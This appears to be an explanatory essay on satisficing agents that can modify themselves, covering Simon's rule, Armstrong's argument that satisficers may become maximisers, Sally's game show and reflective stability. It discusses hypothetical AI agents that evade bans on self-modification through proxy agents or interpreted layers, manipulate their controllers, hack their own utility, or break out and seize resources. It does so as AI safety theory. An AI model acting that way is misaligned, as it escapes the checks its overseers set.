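# How satisficing agents behave when they can modify themselves

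## What is a satisficing agent, and what does it mean for one to modify itself?

A satisficing agent accepts any option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon proposed the idea in the 1950s to describe how people and firms choose when they cannot work everything out. AI safety researchers took it up much later because a powerful machine built to get as much as possible of something has no natural stopping point, while one built to get enough of it seems to have one. But a capable machine may also be able to rewrite its own decision rule, or build another machine to carry on in its place, and a rule that looks modest when it picks among ordinary actions may not pick a modest replacement.

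A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is by the agent's goals. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A maximiser always takes an option with the highest expected utility. A satisficer, in the sense most common in this literature, has a fixed target and accepts any option whose expected utility reaches it. The word is also used in other senses, and some agents called satisficers are really maximisers.

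### Simon's rule for stopping

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed a rule for making decisions that people could actually follow. The chooser's aspiration level divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, and the chooser examines options one at a time and takes the first that is satisfactory. Economic theory at the time assumed that decision-makers have a list of options, a settled ranking of outcomes and enough computing power to find the best option. Simon objected that there was no evidence of people doing such computations in choices of any complexity. In 1956 he named his procedure "satisficing", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice".

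Simon's running example is selling a house. The owner settles on $15,000 as an acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it. Both $16,000 and $25,000 are acceptable by this rule, but a sensible owner would surely prefer $25,000. Simon's main answer to this objection is that the owner may never face that choice, because offers come in one by one and the owner has to take or refuse the $16,000 before anyone offers $25,000.

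Satisficing can greatly reduce the effort of a search. Simon tried a procedure of this kind on two middle-game positions in chess, where sixteen moves (eight a side) allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, and he examined fewer than 100. The reason for the saving is clearest in linear programming, a method for planning under numerical constraints. A planner who wants the best plan has to compare plans, but one who wants a good enough plan can add a minimum pay-off to the constraints and look for any plan that meets them all.

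Simon suggested that a satisficer's aspiration level falls when satisfactory options are hard to find and rises when they are easy to find, and that a persistent chooser may widen the search before lowering the standard. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, add that a run of near misses may lead the house-seller to raise the price. This goes a little beyond Simon, who has the aspiration level rise with success. Wall (2021), in *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing*, turned Simon's remarks into an algorithm in which both the aspiration level and the maximum number of options examined adjust to the difficulty of the search. In her simulated organisations, these adjustments didn't always stabilise the managers' behaviour. As their decisions became more interdependent, their aspiration levels oscillated, sometimes below zero,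 and they searched so intensely that Wall considers it potentially destabilising.

Using a threshold doesn't prove that an agent is a satisficer either. In an appendix, Simon calculates the best acceptance price for a seller who knows the probabilities of all future offers. It equals the average price she would get by refusing today and setting prices optimally from tomorrow on. Suppose tomorrow is the last day, when she will accept any offer, and the average offer is $14,000. Her best threshold today is then $14,000. She is a maximiser, although from the outside she looks like a satisficer with a target. Simon's point was that real sellers lack the information for this calculation, so they start high and find a price by trial and error.

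Philosophers separate the cases by motive. In *How to think about satisficing*, Tucker (2016) imagines a chooser who knows every option and how they all rank. She might take a lesser option because something weighs against the better one, such as a violation of somebody's rights. Tucker calls her a motivated submaximiser, since she wants as much of the good as she can get but also has another concern. A satisficer in his strict sense takes the lesser option because she only wanted enough, and not as a means to anything further. He thinks that most published defences of satisficing defend motivated submaximisation instead. He also thinks the three most prominent objections to strict satisficing fail, which leaves it neither vindicated nor refuted.

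The agents in the basic models of self-modification are closer to Tucker's strict satisficer than to Simon's house-seller. They can calculate the expected utility of every option and are indifferent among the acceptable ones. This difference matters once an agent can modify itself, because an agent that settles for less only to save effort has a clear reason to make itself better at searching.

### Five rules that share the name

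Without the search, Simon's rule is a threshold. It is not obvious what the threshold should apply to, and different choices give different agents. Here U is utility, E is the expected value, P is probability and c is the target.

- A satisficer accepts an option if E[U] ≥ c.
- A bounded-utility maximiser has a utility function that stops rising at some level. In the simplest case it takes the option with the highest E[min(U, c)], so that anything above c counts as c.
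- A success-probability maximiser takes the option with the highest P(U ≥ c).
- A near-optimiser accepts an option if its expected utility falls short of the best available by at most a fixed amount ε.
- A doubly bounded satisficer accepts an option if E[U] lies inside a range, neither below its lower limit nor above its upper one.

The near-optimiser has no target and accepts everything within ε of the best. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, use it to model an agent that tries to maximise and makes small mistakes, and they study how far its performance can decline over time. The near-optimiser belongs on the list because, on any single menu, it behaves just like a satisficer whose target is ε below the best.

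A single menu of options is enough to distinguish most of these agents. Utility is the number of paperclips the agent makes, and the target is 9. The setting comes from Stuart Armstrong's forum post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), which argues that becoming a maximiser is an easy way for a self-improving satisficer to reach its target. Armstrong's satisficer is content once it is 90% sure it has built ten paperclips, which is option A.

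| Option | Result | E[U] | E[min(U, 9)] | P(U ≥ 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 paperclips with probability 0.9, otherwise none | 9 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| B | 9 for certain | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| C | 100,000 with probability 0.001, otherwise none | 100 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| D | 12 for certain | 12 | 9 | 1 |

The satisficer accepts all four, including C, which leaves it with nothing 999 times in 1,000. The bounded-utility maximiser takes B or D and regards C as nearly worthless. It is not quite satisfied with A, because at 8.1 it could still gain 0.9 by removing the risk of failure. This is why Armstrong pictures such an agent obsessively counting the paperclips it already has.

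The success-probability maximiser also takes B or D, so this menu doesn't distinguish it from the bounded-utility maximiser. The two agents differ when they must choose between 8 paperclips for certain and an even chance of 9 or nothing. The bounded-utility maximiser takes the 8, because the gamble's expected value is only 4.5. The success-probability maximiser gambles, because that gives it a one-half chance of reaching 9 and the certain option gives it no chance.

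A near-optimiser with ε = 5 accepts only C, because the best expected utility on the menu is 100 and it rejects anything below 95. If C is removed, the best expected utility is 12, the threshold drops to 7, and A, B and D all become acceptable. Whether a satisficer accepts an option never depends in this way on what else is available.

The doubly bounded satisficer with a range of 8 to 10 accepts A and B. It rejects D, which guarantees twelve paperclips, because twelve is above the upper limit. It accepts A even though A fails one time in ten, because the upper limit restricts the average number of paperclips but not how much the outcome can vary.

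Much of the confusion over these agents comes from the order of two operations, capping and averaging. The bounded-utility maximiser caps the utility of each outcome and then averages, so it maximises E[g(U)], where g(x) = min(x, 9). An agent that averaged first and then capped would maximise g(E[U]). Option C scores 0.009 under the first rule and 9 under the second. A commenter on Armstrong's post gave a more extreme example, a gamble with one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of yielding 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, for an expected yield of ten. This gamble fully satisfies an agent that averages first, but one that caps first would much rather have nine paperclips.

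Maximising E[g(U)] is ordinary expected-utility maximisation, because the capped quantity g(U) gives every outcome a number and so is itself a utility function. Maximising g(E[U]) is not, because g(E[U]) scores a whole gamble, and in general that score can't be reproduced by scoring single outcomes and averaging the scores.

A coin toss makes a good test. For any utility function, the expected utility of tossing a coin between two options lies halfway between theirs. If one option is better than the other, a maximiser must rank the toss below the better one and above the worse. Now let the options be no paperclips for certain and 18 for certain. The doubly bounded satisficer rejects both and accepts the toss, whose expected utility is 9. The satisficer with a target of 9 rejects the zero, accepts the 18, and finds the toss every bit as acceptable as the 18. No utility function over outcomes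 produces either pattern. (If g were strictly increasing, g(E[U]) would rank options just as E[U] does and the order would make no difference. Caps, thresholds and ranges are not strictly increasing.)

Applying a function to an expectation is easily confused with having a bounded utility function over outcomes. Another commenter told Armstrong that a proper satisficer should have a utility of 9 whenever the expected number of paperclips is at least 9, and otherwise a utility equal to that expected number. The commenter preferred a version with a utility of 1 when the expected number is between 8 and 11, and 0 elsewhere. Armstrong answered that this was just a maximiser with a bounded utility function, and the two agreed that they differed only in terminology. But as written, both of the commenter's formulas apply a function to an expectation, so neither is a bounded utility function over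 outcomes. The version with the range is the doubly bounded rule in another notation.

The same problem arises for agents with several goals. Simon allowed for a job-seeker who wants a minimum salary, a tolerable climate and some prestige, with no common scale for the three. Armstrong proposed combining two such targets by measuring each goal's surplus over its own minimum and requiring the expected value of the smaller surplus to be positive. This is stricter than setting a separate expected-utility target for each goal. Suppose a fair coin landing heads leaves the first goal 10 above its minimum and the second 5 below, and tails does the reverse. Each surplus averages 2.5, so the gamble meets both separate targets, but it fails the combined one because the smaller surplus is always −5.

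The satisficer accepts A, B, C and D but can take only one, and its target doesn't determine which, so it needs a tie-breaking rule. When a commenter complained that this made satisficers ill-defined, Armstrong pointed out that a maximiser can face ties too. The reply was that exact ties are rare for a maximiser and routine for a satisficer. Simon's order of search is one possible tie-breaking rule: an agent that finds C first takes C. When someone sells a house, the market sets that order, but Simon admitted that no theory predicts it for chess. An observer who knows an agent's target can therefore predict fairly little about what the agent will do. This is equally true when the options are new versions of the agent.

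### Choosing the next policy

To study what a satisficing agent does when it can modify itself, a model has to include self-modification among the agent's options. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) provides such a model, which Tětek and colleagues later used in their work on near-optimisers.

At each step of the model, the agent acts and the environment responds with something the agent perceives. The history is the record of actions and perceptions so far. A policy specifies the agent's action after every possible history. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of utility with each step into the future, so the total discounted utility of an entire future is at most 1/(1 − γ).

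Self-modification enters through a change in what counts as an action. At step t the agent chooses a pair:

(an act in the world, the policy for step t + 1)

At each step, the agent's current policy selects an action and the policy for the next step. The environment responds, and the next policy then does the same. An agent that doesn't modify itself has a policy that always selects itself as the next policy.

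(The agent picks policies by name, as one might pick a computer program by its text, because the model cannot offer every conceivable policy as a choice. A policy assigns an action to every history. If actions could include all policies, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself. Some policies therefore go without names.)

A pair of this kind also has an expected utility. Suppose the agent can only wait at step 1 and the paperclip menu arrives at step 2. Ignoring the scale and the discounting, waiting and installing a policy has an expected utility of 12 if the policy will take D and 100 if it will take C. The five rules apply to these pairs just as they did to the original four options.

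These results hold only if the agent forecasts its own future correctly. Everitt and colleagues call a forecast realistic if it assumes that the newly installed policy will make the later choices, and ignorant if it assumes that the present policy will keep making them whatever the agent installs. An agent with an ignorant forecast would assign the same value to both installations. The arguments about satisficers generally assume a realistic forecast.

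The model makes two further assumptions. The first is that the agent can make any modification at any moment, which overstates what a real system could do. Everitt and colleagues accept this because a guarantee that holds for an agent with unlimited access to itself also holds for agents with less. The second is modification-independence, which means that the agent's utility and its beliefs about the environment depend only on the acts and perceptions that follow a modification, not on the modification itself. A satisficer in this model therefore gets no utility from being a satisficer, and it judges a replacement for itself only by the replacement's likely effects.

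In this model, an agent whose aspiration level moves during a search, as Simon described, is still following one policy, so it isn't modifying itself. Everitt and colleagues note that common learning algorithms such as Q-learning, which change their responses as experience accumulates, also follow one policy throughout, because a policy already covers every history. Similarly, if an agent's aspiration level drops by a fixed formula after ten failures, the drop is part of its policy. The agent modifies itself when it replaces the formula.

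An agent may also change its behaviour by changing its goals. In a second version of Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent chooses both an act and its utility function for the next step. For example, a chess program might discover a bug in its text interface that lets it submit a command setting its own utility to 1 forever. The two versions overlap almost completely, because a change of goals can produce any change of behaviour. Without further self-modification, any policy is the best policy for some utility function, such as one that gives full utility only when the latest act is what that policy prescribes. A satisficer's adoption of a new target, a new utility function or an entirely new decision rule can therefore count as choosing its next policy.

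Real cases of self-modification are messier than choosing from a list of programs. Everitt and colleagues mention a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its own code, and a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. Tětek and colleagues add that an agent might modify itself indirectly by manipulating the person who controls it, exploiting its own bugs, or influencing the development of a future AI system.

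That last route produces a successor. Writing a new program and letting it take over has the same effect on later events as rewriting oneself into that program, and in both cases the agent has to judge what will happen if a decision-maker of this kind is in charge from now on. A commenter under Armstrong's post pointed out that a satisficer barred from changing its own code could build a maximiser instead. This case doesn't match the formal model exactly, because there the new policy replaces the old one. A separate machine can run alongside its builder, and building it would count as an act in the world. Tětek and colleagues concede that the boundary between altering oneself and altering the world may not be definable for an agent that is physically part of its environment. Where the boundary lies matters little for the question of which decision rules an agent would put in charge of the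 future.

Arbital's *Reflective stability*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, treats building a successor and modifying one's own code as the same choice. A decision rule is reflectively consistent if an agent that uses it approves of successors that use the same rule. It is reflectively stable if the agent approves only of successors that use the same rule. For example, suppose a committee that decides by majority vote must appoint its successor. If it would accept a single chairman just as readily as another majority-voting committee, majority voting is reflectively consistent for it but not reflectively stable.

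Arbital defines stability for one aspect of an agent's thinking at a time, so an agent can have stable goals but an unstable method of choosing. An aspect is stable if, judged by the agent's current way of thinking in that respect, all alternatives seem unacceptable. A stable rule can still have harmful results, and the agent will never choose to give it up.

Reflective consistency does not guarantee that a rule will last, which matters for safety. The rule may survive every rewrite or disappear at the first, depending on which acceptable successor the tie-breaking rule selects. Everitt and colleagues make a similar point against earlier work by Hibbard, who had shown that an agent of a certain design has at least one optimal policy that never modifies itself. They wanted a result about all of the agent's optimal policies, because a designer needs to know that things cannot go wrong, and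 the existence of one such policy does not show that.

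## Why might a satisficer turn itself into a maximiser?

A satisficer accepts a successor if the expected utility of leaving that successor in charge reaches the target. One candidate is an agent that maximises the same utility function U and has no target. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (October 2011), Armstrong argued that a satisficer able to rewrite itself will find this candidate unusually convenient. He concluded that designers should assume satisficers are about as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

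### A convenient way to reach the target

Armstrong's first premise compares two agents that have the same U and act from the same position. In slightly tidier notation than his:

E[U, if a maximiser of U is in charge] ≥ E[U, if a satisficer for U is in charge]

Armstrong's reason is that whichever agent is in charge will have decisions to make. The maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected U, while the satisficer sometimes makes a different one and gets less expected U. He originally gave another reason, that a maximiser would turn itself into a satisficer if satisficers did better by U, but reworded it after a commenter challenged it. For an agent that can modify itself, the original reason is arguably better, because a maximiser that could choose to become a satisficer can't do worse than the satisficer would.

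Suppose the satisficer has some plan with an expected utility of at least c, its target. A competent maximiser would get the highest expected utility available from that position, which is at least what the plan offers and so at least c. Installing a maximiser is therefore acceptable whenever any plan is. If the satisficer knows that its target is attainable, it knows that a maximiser would attain it, even if it doesn't know which plan would work.

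The second premise is that a satisficer with a strategy for reaching its target may find it easier to become a maximiser and leave the strategy to its new self. This is the case when the strategy is complicated and the rewriting is simple, and Armstrong assumed that rewriting is simple for any self-improving agent. For example, designing a paperclip factory is a long job, but changing "stop at the first plan worth 9" to "keep looking for the best plan" might take one line of code.

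But ease plays no part in a satisficer's rule. The agent would accept either the factory or the rewrite, so ease matters only if its tie-breaking rule favours easy options or it happens to find them first. A commenter under Armstrong's post noted that the conclusion follows if the easier options come first and rewriting is one of them. Both assumptions are plausible for an agent with limited computing power, but neither follows from the definition of a satisficer.

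Armstrong also made an exception to the first premise for when other agents penalise an agent specifically for being a maximiser. For example, if every wire supplier refuses to deal with known maximisers, a maximiser might make 5 paperclips where a satisficer would have made 9, because the result depends on what the agent is as well as what it does.

The rewriting also has to work, and if it lowers expected utility by k, the best available expected utility must be at least c + k, where c is the satisficer's target. A satisficer with a low target will therefore accept reckless self-modification if the possible gains are large enough. Suppose the target is 9 paperclips, the best plan is worth 100, and the rewriting has a nine-in-ten chance of failing and leaving the agent with none. The expected utility of trying it is still 10, so the satisficer accepts.

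The one solution Armstrong acknowledged was to ban the satisficer from using any variant of the trick. He thought the ban would have to be exceedingly well programmed, because it would also have to cover building a maximiser.

### Omohundro's argument from exploitation

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already made a broader claim in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007, published in conference proceedings in February 2008). He argued that self-improving systems will be driven to represent their goals as utility functions and to approximate rational economic behaviour, which in practice means maximising expected utility. He expected such systems to converge on an architecture that his companion paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, traces to John von Neumann's work on microeconomics.

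In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture from March 2008, Omohundro argued that a system has a strong motive to improve its own software because any change affects its whole future. The expected utility theorem, as he stated it, holds that any agent that doesn't behave as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function can be exploited, meaning that it can lose resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy. Market competitors and natural selection put pressure only on weaknesses that are currently being exploited, but a machine inspecting its own design would consider every possible weakness and remove those it could fix without using too many resources. The limit of that process is a rational economic agent.

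Omohundro doubted that bans on self-modification would work, because a machine whose goals are served by modifying itself will treat any barrier as a problem to solve. Even a machine built to feel revulsion at changing its own code might create proxy agents to run the forbidden computations, or add an interpreted layer on top of its code and modify that layer instead.

Omohundro's argument, unlike Armstrong's, would give a satisficer a motive to change, but it is unclear whether that motive applies to satisficers. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reconstructed the general argument and concluded that it fails. Mathematicians have proved that an agent behaves as an expected-utility maximiser if its preferences obey four axioms, so the argument needs to show that violating any one of them exposes the agent to a guaranteed loss. Bales found demonstrations of this for three of the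 axioms but none for the fourth, continuity. An agent violates continuity if, for instance, it will not accept any risk of a bad outcome, however small, for the sake of a better one. It may pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk and the same penny to avoid a 0.01% risk, which looks odd but does not guarantee a loss.

That gap is little help to a satisficer, because a satisficer breaks a different axiom, independence. If an agent prefers one option to another, independence requires it to keep that preference when both have the same chance of being replaced by the same third option. A satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips breaks this rule because it prefers 18 paperclips to none, but doesn't prefer 18 to an even chance of 18 or none.

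Whether this exposes the satisficer to exploitation depends on what counts as a loss for it. Suppose it has 18 paperclips, and a trader offers it 12 in exchange, then 9 for the 12. Both offers are acceptable, so it may accept both and give away half its paperclips for nothing, though it would refuse to go down to 8. Measured by U, this is a loss. By the satisficer's own rule it isn't, because 9 is still enough, and Omohundro's definition of exploitation refers to the agent's own values. An agent that cares only about having enough therefore has no reason to repair this weakness.

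*AI prediction case study 5*, which Armstrong later wrote with Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, criticises Omohundro's argument and supports the same conclusion. It treats the claim that an AI could develop Omohundro's drives as nearly certain, but says that the claim that it very likely would needs more assumptions. Real agents can only approximate full rationality, so they get only part of the benefit. An agent that is exploitable in theory may lose very little in practice, just as people lose little to extended warranties and marketing gimmicks. An expected-utility maximiser would find even small avoidable losses intolerable, but an agent that isn't one yet has no reason to agree. It might also regard the change as dangerous, since a maximiser sacrifices anything its utility function omits for the smallest gain in what it includes. A group of agents might also agree to forgo this kind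 of rationality to preserve cohesion.

Even if exploitation pushed a satisficer towards maximising, it would not determine what the agent maximises. A bounded-utility maximiser already satisfies the theorem. Armstrong's argument concerns a successor that maximises U itself, with no cap, and Omohundro's argument gives no reason to expect that successor in particular.

### The game show

Neither argument so far gives an example of a satisficer that *must* change. A commenter on Armstrong's post came up with one, which they admitted was contrived, and Armstrong liked it enough to add it to the post.

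Sally the Satisficer has a target of 9 paperclips and appears on a game show that opens with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, he gives her 10. Before the toss, Sally considers who should decide whether to accept the 9.

| Who makes the later choice | After a loss | After a win | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally, unchanged | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
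| A maximiser | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| An agent that always refuses a first offer | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| A satisficer with a target of 10 | 8 | 10 | 9 |

The commenter compared the first two rows. Sally misses her target if she stays as she is and meets it exactly if she becomes a maximiser, so she rewrites herself.

The problem arises because Sally applies her target afresh at each choice. Before the toss, she needs 9 on average. A loss would give her 8, so a win has to give her 10. After a win, she no longer counts the loss that didn't happen, so she finds 9 good enough, even though she has to refuse it to average 9 across both outcomes.

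The gap can be much larger than one paperclip. If Sally wins with probability p and a loss leaves her d short of the target, a win has to bring her at least

c + d(1 − p)/p

For the fair coin this is 9 + 1 = 10. With a one-in-ten chance of winning, she would need 18 paperclips from a win, but her later self would still be content with 9.

Sally meets her target whether she takes the first prize or refuses it, since refusing leads to 10 paperclips, so her tie-breaking rule decides. The commenter assumed instead that she can't refuse a prize that meets her target. Any tie-breaking rule that sometimes takes the first prize still leaves her below target if she stays unchanged. If she refuses with probability r, staying unchanged is worth 8.5 + r/2, which reaches her target of 9 only when r = 1.

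Another commenter objected that no version of Sally needs to change. The commenter argued that a bounded-utility maximiser would not care whether she won 9 paperclips or 10. This is correct, because with utility capped at 9, both prizes give an average of 8.5. The commenter also argued that a satisficer would see that the game is worth 9 and be content until she lost the toss. This is mistaken if Sally forecasts her own behaviour accurately. The game is worth 9 to someone who will refuse the first prize, but Sally knows she may accept it, so she has to value the game at less than 9.

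A better objection, supported by the last two rows of the table, is that the example proves Sally needs to change but not that she needs to become a maximiser. An agent that simply turns down first offers, with no interest in maximising anything, also gets her to 9 paperclips. So does a satisficer with a target of 10, because it finds 9 paperclips unacceptable. Sally could therefore reach her original target by adopting a higher one, and she would still be a satisficer.

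It also depends on the target exactly equalling the best available result. If the second prize is raised from 10 to 12, an unchanged Sally who refuses with probability r can expect 8.5 + 1.5r. She reaches her target of 9 if she refuses at least one time in three. An unbiased tie-breaking rule, such as tossing another coin, would easily achieve this, so she has no need to change.

### Choosing the whole policy at the start

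Sally's difficulty disappears if she chooses once instead of twice. In updateless decision theory, a proposal about how rational agents should choose, an agent picks the best policy before it receives any information, then follows it whatever it learns. A satisficer can do the same but pick a policy that is good enough, not necessarily the best. The policy of taking the first prize is worth 8.5 and the policy of refusing it is worth 9, so only the second is acceptable. Sally adopts it, and if she wins she refuses the 9 paperclips without having modified herself.

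The two versions of Sally also differ after a loss. The Sally who chooses act by act has 8 paperclips, one short of her target of 9, so she would have to consider any further way to get paperclips if there were one. The Sally who chose a policy met her target in expectation before the toss, and her policy already allowed for ending up with 8.

Armstrong instead concluded in the edited post that "timeless" satisficers, his word for agents that choose in this way, would behave as maximisers anyway in many situations. He added that such an agent might still turn itself into a maximiser as a precaution if it wasn't sure it could work out all the right strategies in advance. But in the game show, the acceptable policy is also the best one only because Sally's target is the most she can get.

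A reply in the thread pointed out that an updateless satisficer stays closer to the original satisficer than to a maximiser, because its old tie-breaking rule still chooses among the policies that meet the target. If the host offers 9 paperclips, then 10, then 12, Sally's three policies are worth 8.5, 9 and 10. A maximiser would hold out for the 12. Stopping at 10 and holding out both meet Sally's target, so a tie-breaking rule that prefers the shorter show will stop her at 10.

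Choosing whole policies removes the need for self-modification in Sally's case, but self-modification remains acceptable. "Become a maximiser at once" is itself a policy, worth 10 in the longer show, and a tie-breaking rule that favours simple instructions might well select it.

### Does the satisficer have a motive?

Several commenters under Armstrong's post questioned whether a satisficer would ever turn itself into a maximiser. One asked whether the agent would be satisfied to stay a satisficer if doing so had a high enough expected utility. The reply was that becoming a maximiser meets the target by itself, whereas staying a satisficer might not. If staying a satisficer always met the target, the agent would be content to remain one and would never get anything done.

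The first part of the reply is correct, but it shows only that both options may be available. The second part applies to an agent that expects its later self to do the work and never checks whether it will. An agent that forecasts accurately would see that postponing forever produces no paperclips, and would reject that policy. If it predicts that its later self will build the factory in time, it can remain a satisficer and still get the factory built.

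Another commenter agreed that a satisficer above its target has no incentive to change, but thought it would often be below. Someone replied that an agent below its target could just make the decisions a maximiser would make. Sally is a counterexample to that reply, because her later self will make the decision that matters, and by then she will no longer think she is below the target.

A second group of objections concerned risk. One commenter suggested that a satisficer would prefer cautious strategies, whereas a maximiser might buy any lottery ticket with a positive expected return. Armstrong agreed that a satisficer can be more risk-averse, but replied that this is why it produces less expected U. His inequality therefore still holds, but it compares only expected U, and a maximiser that scores higher on average may well be more likely to end up with nothing.

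A satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips is indifferent between 20 paperclips for certain and a 90% chance of an astronomical number with a 10% chance of none, because both options have an expected value above 9. One objector expected it to take the 20, then suggested that it would at least prefer the option that guarantees it will *continue* to be satisfied. But its rule requires only an acceptable option now, not that it stay above the target later. Adding that requirement creates a new problem. Expected utility changes as information arrives, so an agent forbidden ever to let it drop below the target could blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it got there, to prevent any new information from lowering it.

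One commenter thought a satisficer would avoid trying to take over the world, because the attempt would provoke opposition and might fail. In their view, the satisficer would do better to make modest demands, which humans, or a rising AI anxious to placate rivals, would probably grant. Nobody in the thread answered this directly, but the natural reply is that a maximiser can also foresee opposition, and will make modest demands when those yield the most expected U. The objection does hold if others would oppose an agent for being a maximiser, rather than for what it does, which is Armstrong's exception.

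### Is the result built into the definition?

A satisficer defined as a bounded-utility maximiser would refuse to turn itself into an agent that maximises U without a cap. Such a successor might pass up 9 certain paperclips for a one-in-a-thousand chance of 100,000, a gamble that the bounded-utility maximiser regards as nearly worthless.

Two commenters proposed agents that would avoid becoming maximisers, but both agents are maximisers already. The first suggested penalising every paperclip above the ninth, so that the agent would be averse to becoming a maximiser. The reply was that this agent might take over the universe to build ever better ways of checking that there were exactly nine paperclips. The second defined a satisficer as an agent that accounts for the resources its own calculations use, and so would see that maximising uses too many. This agent is still a maximiser because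 it maximises a utility function that includes those resources.

The most persistent critic in the thread called Armstrong's argument tautological because Armstrong had given his satisficer the same utility function as a maximiser and placed the satisficing outside it. The critic argued that an agent will see anything outside its utility function as an unnecessary imposition and ignore it as soon as it can. He compared the model to describing an honest man as someone who wants as much money as possible, lives under the law, and can stop the law applying to him whenever he likes. Armstrong answered that his model fitted the ordinary meaning of "satisficer", an agent that is content with a certain outcome even though it might prefer a better one.

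The critic is right that the inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, since a maximiser of U is by construction the best agent at getting U. But the honest-man comparison goes too far. A man who wants more money has a reason to escape the law, whereas a satisficer above its target has no reason to escape its target, because its rule doesn't rank more U above enough U. It will become a maximiser or remain a satisficer depending on which option is convenient. The word "want" in the title of Armstrong's post suggests a pull towards maximising that his argument doesn't establish.

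The inequality also doesn't automatically hold for an agent with several targets because, as a commenter pointed out, maximising one thing could destroy the chance of getting enough of another. Armstrong's proposal to combine two targets through the smaller surplus restores the argument, because a maximiser of that combined quantity will meet the combined requirement if anything can. But if the agent keeps two separate targets, the same successor can fail it. The coin toss that leaves one goal 10 above its minimum and the other 5 below meets both separate targets on average, but scores −5 on the combined measure. Suppose the only alternative leaves both goals 1 below their minimum for certain. A maximiser of the smaller surplus would choose that alternative, which scores −1, and miss both targets.

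### Permitted, and sometimes required

Six years after the original post, Armstrong wrote in *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* that satisficers are not reflectively stable, because a satisficer can design a successor that is not a satisficer. They are not even reflectively consistent, he wrote, because in some situations a satisficer will prefer becoming a maximiser to staying as it is.

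The first claim holds. If a single-target satisficer can reach its target, rewriting itself is reliable enough and takes few enough resources, and nobody punishes maximisers, then its rule permits it to become one. The second claim needs a qualification. Sally has to reject an exact copy of herself, so an agent that chooses act by act must occasionally change itself. But her rule doesn't favour a maximiser over a satisficer with a target of 10, since both would serve her equally well.

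## Which successors does a satisficer accept, and how varied are they?

Arbital classifies satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. A satisficer approves of building another satisficer, but it may just as readily approve of building a maximiser, because it expects the results to be good enough.

Armstrong's denial of consistency in *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* depends on a stricter view of how much of the rule a successor must share. If any satisficer for U counts, whatever its target, Sally can appoint one with a higher target, and Arbital is right that she is consistent. If only an exact copy counts, she must reject the copy, and Armstrong is right.

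In many situations, a satisficer can accept an exact copy of itself. Suppose the copy will learn something before it chooses, and whatever it learns, at least one of the options it then has will meet the target. The copy then gets at least the target in every case, and therefore on average, so the original can approve it without knowing how it breaks ties. A copy can fall short only if, as in Sally's game, it might learn something that leaves it with no option that meets the target.

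### Why the relation runs one way

In *Agents that don’t become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong gave a short explanation of why satisficers can become maximisers but not the reverse. A satisficer can be written as an agent that maximises g(E[U]), where g(x) is 0 if x is below the target c and 1 otherwise. A maximiser picks policy p over policy q if

E[U | p] > E[U | q]

Since g never falls as its input rises, it follows that

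g(E[U | p]) ≥ g(E[U | q])

and so the satisficer may pick p too. The strict inequality has become a weak one. If p is worth 12 paperclips, q is worth 9 and the target is 9, then g gives both policies a 1. The maximiser has to take p, and the satisficer can take either.

So whenever the target can be reached, every choice a maximiser makes is open to a satisficer, while some of the satisficer's choices are closed to a maximiser. (If the target is out of reach, g gives every policy a 0, and an agent written in this way may do anything at all. Under the plain threshold rule nothing is acceptable, and the designer has to add an instruction for that case.)

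A satisficer can accept a maximiser as its successor, but a maximiser will accept a satisficer only if it expects the satisficer to do as well as a maximiser would. In the game show, a satisficer with a target of 10 does as well as a maximiser.

An agent that can leave a rule but can't return to it will probably leave it eventually. Suppose that at each step a satisficer has a 1% chance of adopting a design that never changes again. The 1% is invented, as nobody has measured such a rate. The chance that the agent has adopted such a design passes one half at step 69 and reaches 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, by step 500.

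This depends on the rate being above zero. A satisficer whose tie-breaking rule leaves its code alone whenever that is acceptable may never drift. The drift can also end in any design that would keep itself unchanged, not only in a maximiser of U. A paperclip maximiser would stay as it is because it expects almost any other design to make fewer paperclips. A simple program that can press a button but cannot rewrite anything would also stay as it is. If the 1% consists of 0.9% for the button presser and 0.1% for the maximiser, the agent ends up as a button presser nine times out of ten.

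### One button, many successors

In a March 2015 forum post, Armstrong argued that the main problem with satisficers is that their behaviour is undefined. He had previously thought it was their move to maximising. People picture an agent that does the minimum required to reach its goal, but they never specify what "minimum required" means, and giving the agent a target doesn't define it.

His example is an agent with a target of 0.5 that can press a button within a minute to create one paperclip, which is enough to meet the target. The agent could press the button and do nothing else, or rewrite itself as a program dedicated to pressing it. It could become a maximiser of its own utility function u, since that still gets the button pressed, or of some unrelated function v, if maximising v happens to involve pressing the button. It could break out, send a subagent to turn the universe into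 cream cheese, and then press the button. It could write a giant piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, force people on Reddit to think of creative ways to press the button, and carry out the best one. The agent's rule permits all of these because each meets the target.

The function u is deliberately odd. It grows with the square of the number of paperclips, but a special exponential reward starts at 10¹⁰⁰ paperclips, and at a vastly higher number the agent also gets a tiny amount of utility from human frowns. None of this matters to a satisficer that only wants a utility of 0.5, but it would matter to a successor that maximises u. A designer who checked u only near 0.5 would miss the part that such a successor would try to reach.

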